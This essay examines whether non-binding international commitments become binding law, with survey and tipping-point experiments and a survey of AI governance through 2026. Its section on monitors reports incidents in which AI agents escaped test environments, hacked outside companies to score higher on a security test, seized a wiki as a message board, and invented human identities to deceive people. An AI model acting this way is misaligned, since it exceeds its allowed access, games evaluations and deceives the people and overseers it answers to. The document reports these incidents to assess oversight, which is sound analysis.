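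In late 2018, 2,230 American adults read about a hypothetical future in which the United States had either joined the agreement and pledged to cut its emissions by 25 percent within ten years, or refused to join. They were then asked to choose between doing nothing and a 25 percent cut that would cost the average household $32 a month. The cut was preferred by 64 percent when the country had refused to join and by 78 percent when it had made the pledge.

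The pledge had a larger effect when the alternative was a 10 percent cut costing $10 a month. Support for the bigger cut rose from 36 to 65 percent, with increases among Democrats, Republicans and independents. In a second experiment, where the bigger cut was priced at $128 a month, the pledge raised support for it from 19 to 45 percent, still short of a majority.

A third experiment varied the size of the pledge. When the government had pledged only 10 percent, support for the 25 percent cut over the smaller one fell to 28 percent, lower than with no pledge. Respondents seem to have treated the pledge as the standard for what was enough. A pledge of 30 percent, which neither policy would have met, produced 57 percent support, less than a pledge of exactly 25 percent did. A weak pledge can make stronger action less popular, which is a more specific version of the complaint that soft law takes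 the place of real rules.

Tingley and Tomz also told some respondents, chosen at random, that the agreement was voluntary, and this made no difference. The other respondents may have assumed that the agreement was voluntary anyway, and none of them read about a legally binding target, so the result doesn't show that voters are indifferent to legal form.

*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, by Tingley and Tomz, tested the effect of foreign criticism in a related experiment with 2,884 Americans. Respondents read about a government that had pledged a 25 percent cut and then made a cut of 25 percent, 5 percent or nothing. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

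| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent | 73% | 70% |

Foreign shaming lowered approval of the government only when it had kept part of its promise. Few respondents approved of a government that had done nothing, even without foreign criticism, and most still supported a criticised government if it had fully complied. Without criticism, moving from partial to full compliance raised approval by nine points. When foreign countries criticised the government only if it fell short, the same move raised approval by about thirty points.

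A government can avoid much of this loss of approval without changing its policy. When it apologised and promised to do more, the loss after a 5 percent cut fell from 22 points to 8. Defiance helped much less. The experiment could not show how often a government can apologise before people stop believing it.

Praise may be better than shame at persuading governments to join agreements. In a survey experiment about a hypothetical ban on explosive weapons, praise from other countries increased public support for joining, while shaming did not. This fits Petrova's argument that campaigners recruited governments to the landmine treaty by praising leaders.

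These experiments show the effect a pledge could have if voters knew about it. Tingley and Tomz gave every respondent a short, clear account of the promise and the policy, and in the shaming experiment they analysed only people who had understood most of it. In real life, many people would never hear that a foreign government had complained. Approval in a survey is also several steps from a change in policy, and those steps differ in countries without competitive elections. The experiments are good evidence that a promise can influence American opinion without legal force, but weak evidence about how governments act.

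### A tipping point at one quarter

Finnemore and Sikkink estimated from past cascades that norms tip once about a third of states adopt them. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tried to produce a tipping point under controlled conditions. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Nobody knew how large the group was, yet each group quickly settled on a single name.

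The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21 percent, and the old name survived. On average, only 6 percent of the other participants in these groups were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and the new name prevailed every time, with at least 72 percent of the other participants adopting it. In one case, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

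The model behind the experiment explains how a quarter can be enough. In it, people remember roughly their last 12 rounds and choose the name that seems most likely to match their next partner's. If 15 percent of partners use the new name, the chance that someone has met it in more than half of those 12 rounds is about one in 1,500. At 25 percent, it is about one in 70. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so above a certain level switching leads to more switching.

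The tipping point is lower if people have shorter memories and somewhat higher if they are attached to the old convention. Centola and colleagues say that 25 percent is not a universal value. Earlier estimates for other settings ranged from 10 to 40 percent.

Diplomacy differs from the naming game in ways that mostly make tipping harder. The players had no reason to care which name won, as long as their choices matched. A government deciding whether to limit a weapon or a technology cares a lot about the content of the rule, and it may gain most if everyone else accepts the limit and it does not. Each new adopter can then increase the advantage of refusing.

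The players also had equal power and met at random. A quarter of the UN's 193 members is about 48 states, but 48 small states cannot put as much pressure on the United States or China as 48 that include their main allies and trading partners. The researchers arranged for the confederates never to waver, whereas a government that champions a norm can lose an election, and its successor may drop the norm.

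The result applies best where governments mainly want to do what the others do, as with technical standards or a common format for reporting accidents. A determined minority might well change what everyone does in those cases. The result applies much less to rules that require a powerful state to give something up.

In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, participants' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, so they had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the disadvantage of differing from others. A threshold model predicted nearly all the results. But many groups kept the norm after it had become bad for them, and most switched only with help, such as a shared understanding of what they would gain. A declaration might similarly help governments by showing each that others are ready to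 change, if the signatures are sincere.

### The missing count

No published study appears to have counted how many soft-law texts later became treaties, so claims that non-binding norms often or rarely harden are based on examples.

The first obstacle to counting how often soft law hardens is the lack of a complete list of soft law instruments. Governments register treaties with the United Nations, but there is no equivalent for soft law. Since 2023, American law has required the State Department to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress. In time, these reports will give researchers a list that wasn't selected for success, though only for one country.

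Researchers would also need a rule for deciding when a text has hardened. The General Assembly adopted conventions two years after its declaration on racial discrimination (1963), 12 years after the one on women (1967), nine years after the one on torture (1975) and 14 years after the one on enforced disappearance (1992). It has not followed its declarations on religious intolerance (1981), minorities (1992) or human rights defenders (1998) with conventions. But the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights already protected religious freedom and banned torture, so parts of some declarations were already binding when written. A count would have to track individual commitments, preferably with coders who match the wording of declarations and treaties before they know which cases are regarded as successes. It would also have to record whether each treaty entered into force and which states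 it bound.

Differences in age make it hard to calculate how often declarations lead to treaties. Suppose 12 of 100 declarations from the 1980s have led to treaties, and one of 100 from the 2020s. The combined figure of 6.5 percent would mean little, because the newer declarations have had only a few years. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who joined a trial at different times, avoids this problem. It estimates the chance of hardening in each year among the declarations that have not yet hardened, so recent ones count only for the years they have existed.

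The list would need to be fairly long. If ten out of 200 texts had hardened, the best estimate would be 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 3 and 9 percent. Ten versions of the same principles should not count as ten independent texts, or a subject on which governments keep repeating themselves would dominate the result.

To learn whether declarations help produce treaties, researchers would also need comparable topics on which governments had written no declaration. If treaties followed on 12 of 100 topics with a declaration and 12 of 100 without one, the declarations would have made no difference to the number of treaties.

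Selection could bias this comparison in either direction. Declarations look powerful in cases like the Universal Declaration, where governments already planned a treaty, and useless in cases like the forest principles, where they had already failed to agree on one. A fair comparison would have to match subjects by how close governments were to a treaty when they chose a softer text, which governments have good reasons to hide during negotiations.

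## Which AI commitments have become binding so far

By early December 2026, no multilateral treaty devoted to AI was in force, but the EU, California and New York had enacted laws that resemble earlier voluntary promises.

Resemblance between a law and a voluntary promise is weak evidence that the promise hardened into law, because people working on the same problem at the same time often have the same ideas. The case for hardening is stronger if the law came later, it repeats unusual wording from the promise, and its drafters acknowledged using the promise. The case is weaker if legislators were already preparing a law before anyone made the promise. The table covers only law and procedure, not whether anyone kept a voluntary promise.

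| Earlier text | What followed | Outcome by December 2026 | What the later text owes to the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Domestic statute, at EU level | The definition of AI, but few of the duties |
| AI companies' promises to the White House, 2023 | Executive order, 2023 | Binding domestic rule, revoked in 2025 | Some of its subjects |
| AI companies' promises at Seoul, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | Tighter non-binding procedures under an existing law | Probably part of its structure |
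| The same promises at Seoul | California and New York laws, 2025 | Domestic statutes | The central idea and some wording, perhaps by way of company policies |
| Soft law surveyed by the Council of Europe, 2020 | Framework Convention on AI, 2024 | Treaty, not in force | The definition of AI and some general principles |
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, 2026 | Slightly tighter procedures | Little |
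| UN Global Digital Compact, 2024 | UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | Tighter non-binding procedures | Their creation |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Nothing binding | None | Nothing |

### The OECD principles and the EU's AI Act

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) calls them the first intergovernmental document on AI and notes that the G20 based its own principles on them. Governments that adhere to them promise only their best efforts. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds companies directly, and people can rely on it in ordinary courts.

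The clearest link between the two texts is their definition of an AI system. The European Commission's 2021 proposal described software working towards "a given set of human-defined objectives", a phrase from the OECD's 2019 definition. In November 2023, a month before the EU's legislators agreed on the Act, the OECD revised its definition to describe a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the Act repeats these words. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that open an EU law, says the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The EU also influenced the OECD, which revised its definition partly to inform the EU's negotiations.

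A definition determines which products a law covers but imposes no duties, and most of the Act's duties have other origins. The technical documentation and the checks before sale come largely from EU product safety law, and according to the recitals, the ethical principles come from the EU's own 2019 expert guidelines. Political preparation also began early. Twenty-five European countries agreed to cooperate on AI in 2018, and in July 2019, two months after the OECD principles were adopted, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose legislation within 100 days of becoming Commission president.

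All 38 OECD members accepted the OECD's AI principles, but few of those outside the EU have passed a law comparable to the EU's. The EU would therefore probably have passed an AI law without the OECD, though perhaps with a different definition of AI.

Some binding AI rules were proposed or enacted before the soft law they resemble, so the resemblance does not by itself show hardening. The European Commission proposed the AI Act's ban on social scoring in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its recommendation against the practice. Both the OECD principles and the Act call for people to be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but California passed a law against using undisclosed bots to sell goods or influence votes in 2018, before either text.

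The Act is binding, but its future is unsettled. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks the Act has faltered. He points to repeated delays in implementing it and the political difficulty of enforcing it against the leading AI developers.

### The White House promises and an order that lasted fifteen months

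In July 2023 seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models before release, share information about risks, and protect "unreleased model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. These promises were national, so they are not soft law in the strict sense, but later texts reused some of their wording. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, which is close to a sunset clause, one of Floridi's four indicators.

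President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, which the White House presented as building on the July promises. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations). The reports had to cover the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The July promises had already covered the last two subjects, and reporting on them was now compulsory, but the order did not require companies to run the tests.

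Most of the order applied only to federal agencies. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, explains that Congress was still debating its approach, so the administration had to work within existing law. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required companies to report regularly. The order, like the American policy on landmines, was easy to undo. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it and before the department had finished the regulation.

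Part of the order survived in California's 2025 statute, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. But that number came from officials and does not appear in the companies' promises.

### Safety frameworks from Seoul to California

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a document, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. The list of safeguards included security for "unreleased model weights", the phrase used in the White House text. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

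EU ministers gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies made these promises in Seoul. The Act's text already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, so these legal duties can't have come from the Seoul promises.

But the Act left the details to a code of practice and called for the officials organising it to take international approaches into account. Under the code, which appeared in July 2025, companies that sign it must write a safety and security framework, sort risks into tiers and decide in advance which levels are acceptable. This closely resembles what companies had promised at Seoul. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. So the Seoul promises seem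 to have influenced how companies carry out a binding duty that did not depend on them.

The connection is more direct in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and secures "unreleased model weights". The same phrase appeared in a promise to the White House a little over two years before the law was signed, and then in an international commitment.

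Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also omits the promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high. If a company puts that promise in its framework, California can enforce it only until the company removes it.

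When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. This is good evidence that a voluntary practice became law, but weaker evidence that the Seoul text was responsible, because the practice was older. Anthropic had published such a framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. California's legislators had also started before Seoul. Senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill requiring a written safety protocol in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. Seoul may have mattered mainly by spreading the practice to more companies and so making a law requiring it less controversial.

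New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and modeled the text closely on California's statute, which had grown out of company practice. The law is due to apply from January 2027.

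The European and Californian rules still differ a good deal. Schwab and colleagues summarise a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that the categories of harm do not match. California attaches its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither term has a direct counterpart in EU law. The two systems also share gaps, since neither requires companies to report near misses or combines related incidents that are each too small to report.

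The EU's rules may or may not change how companies behave elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that the GDPR spread because firms had to rebuild their data systems for Europe and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe, so the European rules need not affect anyone else. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and a separate model for each market would be expensive, so companies that signed the code would follow it worldwide.

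### Laws with no declaration behind them

Much of the binding law on AI has no visible connection to an international commitment. China's rules for companies offering generative AI to the public took effect in August 2023, almost three months before the first AI safety summit. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It followed a campaign by victims, some of them schoolchildren.

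Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU, Brazil and Kenya. They recorded four kinds of provision: duties to assess serious risks, model evaluation, prohibitions, and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had at least three kinds, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required developers to evaluate their models.

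The binding rules that did exist often predated general-purpose AI. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define it, and four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than it. Duties to report incidents mostly relied on channels that governments had built for other purposes. An AI company or its customers can therefore be subject to a binding rule that did not originate in any AI declaration.

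The mapping runs to the end of July 2026, so it cannot show whether the other 78 percent will harden. It suggests that governments have found it much easier to agree on which subjects to address than to impose duties on the companies that build the models.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention requires governments to ensure their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, that person must be able to learn about the system and challenge its decisions. Governments must also assess risks repeatedly and be able to ban particular uses.

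The treaty drew on earlier soft law, but no declaration gradually hardened into it. In 2020 a preparatory committee surveyed the existing guidelines and concluded that a binding text would usefully complement them. The negotiators who took over in 2022 had a mandate to write a treaty. They took its definition of an AI system almost word for word from a voluntary OECD text, and the AI Act also uses that definition.

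Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the talks, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated them, although the United States was an observer without a vote. They disagreed most sharply about private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty's duties to cover companies unless a government opted out, while the United States wanted them to cover only public authorities, and contractors acting for them, unless a government chose to include companies. American negotiators said they could not sign otherwise, because they lacked the legal authority at home to impose such duties on companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

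The treaty follows the American design, although the Commission secured a requirement that each government declare how it will treat companies. The Council of Europe's summary describes the result more favourably. A government that does not apply the treaty's specific duties to companies must take other measures that meet the treaty's purpose. These measures are legally required, but each government can largely decide what they are.

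Campaign groups argued that most of the danger comes from privately designed AI and that leaving companies out would make the treaty symbolic. They took part in the plenary meetings, but governments had excluded them from the group that drafted the text. Hoxtell notes that companies' attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, and that they had realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them.

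The two sides reversed their positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had just insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and would not accept it in the treaty. The final text does not apply to national defence, and it exempts activities that protect national security, while stating that these must respect international law.

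The EU could accept a weaker treaty because its own companies would be subject to the AI Act anyway, and many of its governments preferred broad membership to strict rules. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers ratification under Trump highly unlikely. The negotiators thus weakened the treaty partly for a country that will probably not be bound by it, though the concession may have helped to win over the other countries that had asked for it.

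The Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification for the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 23 October 2026. The ratification is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced after a ceremony in Chișinău on 15 May. No news of a second ratification had appeared by early December.

The treaty requires five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. Four more are needed, and three of those must come from Council members because the EU is not one, although all its member states are. Fifteen Council members have signed individually. The treaty cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even four ratifications in December 2026 would not bring it into force before April 2027.

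Some websites say the Council of Europe's AI treaty is already in force. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) wrote that Britain, France and Norway were among the countries that had ratified the treaty, and that it would take effect that November. None of the three had ratified it by October 2026, and France appears on the list of signatories only through the EU.

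Governments have declared different ways of covering companies under the treaty. Norway will apply its principles and duties to companies in full, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU, the only party so far, will apply the principles and duties through the AI Act, which entered into force 21 months before the EU ratified the treaty. The treaty adds little to what EU law already required of companies.

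The Council of Europe has also produced new soft law to help carry out the treaty. HUDERIA, its method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, is voluntary and open to countries that have not signed. The treaty's principles are so broad that this guidance may determine much of what they mean in practice. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course on HUDERIA in June 2025.

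### Autonomous weapons: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In November 2019, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The principles state that humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Much of this restated law that already bound the members. The principles also call the convention an appropriate framework for the subject, although its consensus rule had prevented a ban on landmines in 1996.

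In 2023 the members asked an expert group to formulate elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, gave its midweek count in a notice titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

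Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then changed.

| Time | Proposed text |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
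| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold writes for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in private. But the outcome is not in doubt, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

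The optimistic view has some merit, because the expert group had previously worked only on elements of an instrument and governments will now work on the instrument itself. The verb also matters less than the argument over it suggests. A committee with a mandate to "elaborate" a treaty produced the UN cybercrime convention, but that mandate specified a convention from the start. The Geneva mandate leaves the legal form open, and any member can still block a binding text in 2028.

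The 98 supporters are about half of the world's states, well above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to tip. Their number did not change the result, because a consensus rule lets a single opponent block a decision. Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as Canada and its allies did with landmines.

### New institutions and pending bills

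The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has not led to a binding rule, and it is the kind of summit text that Floridi considers substitutive. But only ten months have passed. The OECD principles had not led to any law after ten months either, although the EU was already openly preparing one.

At the United Nations, a non-binding text produced institutions within a year. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about its governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts are to summarise research without prescribing policy, and the resolution scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. This counts as only a modestly tighter procedure because, unlike the CSCE's review meetings, neither body has the task of checking whether governments keep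 their commitments.

China proposed another institution in July 2025, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Its founding agreement could be a treaty, but such agreements often deal mostly with membership, voting and money, so it might contain few rules on how governments or companies may use AI. The organisation would give governments another place to negotiate and possibly to promote rival texts. It does not make any earlier AI commitment binding, so it does not by itself count as hardening.

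By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, so the rules in California and New York could remain.

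| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some harm their models cause |

If Congress passed any of these bills, it would be hard to show that the earlier promises had influenced it. All the bills deal with testing, which companies promised the White House in 2023, but any serious law on dangerous models probably would too. The power to block a model comes closest to the Seoul promise that California and New York left out, although the bills would let the government make a decision that the companies in Seoul reserved for themselves. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government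 require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and only one Republican has backed it.

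## The conditions for hardening, and whether AI commitments meet them

Most of the AI laws of 2024 and 2025 came from legislatures that had started work before companies or governments made the promises those laws resemble, so the laws provide little evidence about what turns an international commitment into binding law. The older cases suggest eight conditions that might matter: precise wording, scheduled review meetings, monitors who can see the conduct, linkage to other issues, a committed state sponsor, a triggering event, participation by the states that matter, and enough time.

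A single text that hardened without a condition shows that the condition isn't necessary. Showing that a condition helped is much harder with so few cases. Whether it helped also depends on which outcome is being measured, because a condition that does little to produce a treaty may still change conduct a lot where no treaty exists.

### Precise wording

The Universal Declaration's broad principles led to treaties, so precision is not necessary for hardening. Precision can save time, though, as the detail in the nuclear guidelines probably did.

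Precision matters more for conduct, because critics must be able to identify a breach. Few AI declarations are precise enough for that. One exception was the promise companies made at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, which let a tracker count the companies that failed to do so. Whether a framework keeps risk low is much harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

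In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was "very low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, examined the argument. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this rating, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Under the Stockholm Document, by contrast, an inspector could check whether an exercise had 13,000 troops by counting them.

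Companies can also withdraw their clearest promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by campaigner Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be true, but outsiders could have recognised a breach of a promise to stop fairly easily.

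### Review meetings

Review meetings seem to matter little to whether a text becomes law. Governments reviewed the forest principles for decades without agreeing on a treaty, while the Universal Declaration led to two treaties even though it had no review clause. The meetings helped more with governments' conduct in the Helsinki process, where they gave monitors a deadline and an audience, and gave diplomats repeated chances to tighten the wording.

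AI summits have taken place about once a year since 2023, but the subject keeps changing. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, notes that within two years of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and the Paris meeting had replaced "safety" with "action". Many attendees thought it was more like a trade show. No summit has made governments answer for their earlier promises, as the Soviet delegates had to at Belgrade. The UN's scientific panel, which first met in July 2026, is not tasked with doing so either.

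Company reports are a partial substitute. Anthropic's second Risk Report covers February to July 2026. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Repeated ratings let outsiders follow changes over time, but the company rates itself on a scale it chose.

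### Monitors who can see the conduct

Governments drafted several of the treaties without help from monitors, but where soft law seems to have changed conduct by itself, outsiders could usually see the breaches. The boys in Vilnius knew their school had expelled them, and Lyudmila Alekseeva could go there and question the teachers. People injured by landmines can testify. Tracing a cyberattack to a government takes much longer, which is one reason the cyber norms have restrained states less.

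Many of AI companies' promises cover conduct that no outsider experiences. If a company skips a safety test or guards an unreleased model badly, there may be no victim to complain. Outsiders usually learn of a problem when an AI system affects them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

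Companies can also overlook their own incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents during security tests. Someone had misconfigured the tests, so models that were supposed to be in a closed simulation were on the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, and in August staff assembling material for METR found a fourth incident, from January, in the transcripts the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Having to prepare material for an outsider helped Anthropic's staff find the fourth incident.

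Optimists can reply that evaluators like METR will fill the role of the Helsinki monitors. METR's access has grown quickly. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

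On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this was the best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

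This is substantive criticism, and Anthropic let METR publish it. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the company's internal report, so they could judge the report's argument better than the company's conduct. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

The terms have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic. METR published two results on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low,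 but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Helsinki monitors similarly compared a government's conduct with the standard that government had stated.

The second publication shows the limits of this access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms, but readers still have to trust its judgement. The Moscow Helsinki Group, by contrast, gave names and addresses that a journalist could check.

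Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges rightly objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

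The Helsinki precedent sets a lower standard than banking does. Yuri Orlov's group had no authority and no access to official files. It had influence because it told foreign governments what the Soviet government wanted to hide. METR has much better access, and its staff do not risk being sent to a labour camp, but a company can withhold the details that would make METR's findings most useful. Some evidence suggests that METR's reviews change what companies write. For example, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its February report after the review. It is less clear whether the reviews change how companies train their models.

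Government testers could be more independent. Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on agents that invented human identities and used them to deceive people during its tests. But testers who receive a finished model cannot see how the company trained it or what the company does with other models internally.

Employees can see those things. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says the world lacks these tools today. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown or accuse any company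 of breaking a promise. The signatures show that many insiders will publicly support a common position, but monitors have to report specific conduct, and most of the details are confidential.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

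Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right because much of the relevant information is confidential. If OpenAI is right, someone who shares too much with an evaluator can lose their job under ordinary confidentiality rules. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished them for doing their work. Either way, colleagues with something to report have reason to be careful, which weakens the hope that staff can be monitors.

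Losing a job is a much smaller penalty than Orlov's, and the three could tell their story to the press. California's SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers, but this does not cover reports to a private evaluator.

All four companies in METR's trial were American. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can download and test the models, but outsiders have no comparable access to the companies themselves. AI therefore has some capable monitors, but they work mostly with the companies' permission and in the United States, only one of the two countries that matter most.

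### Linkage

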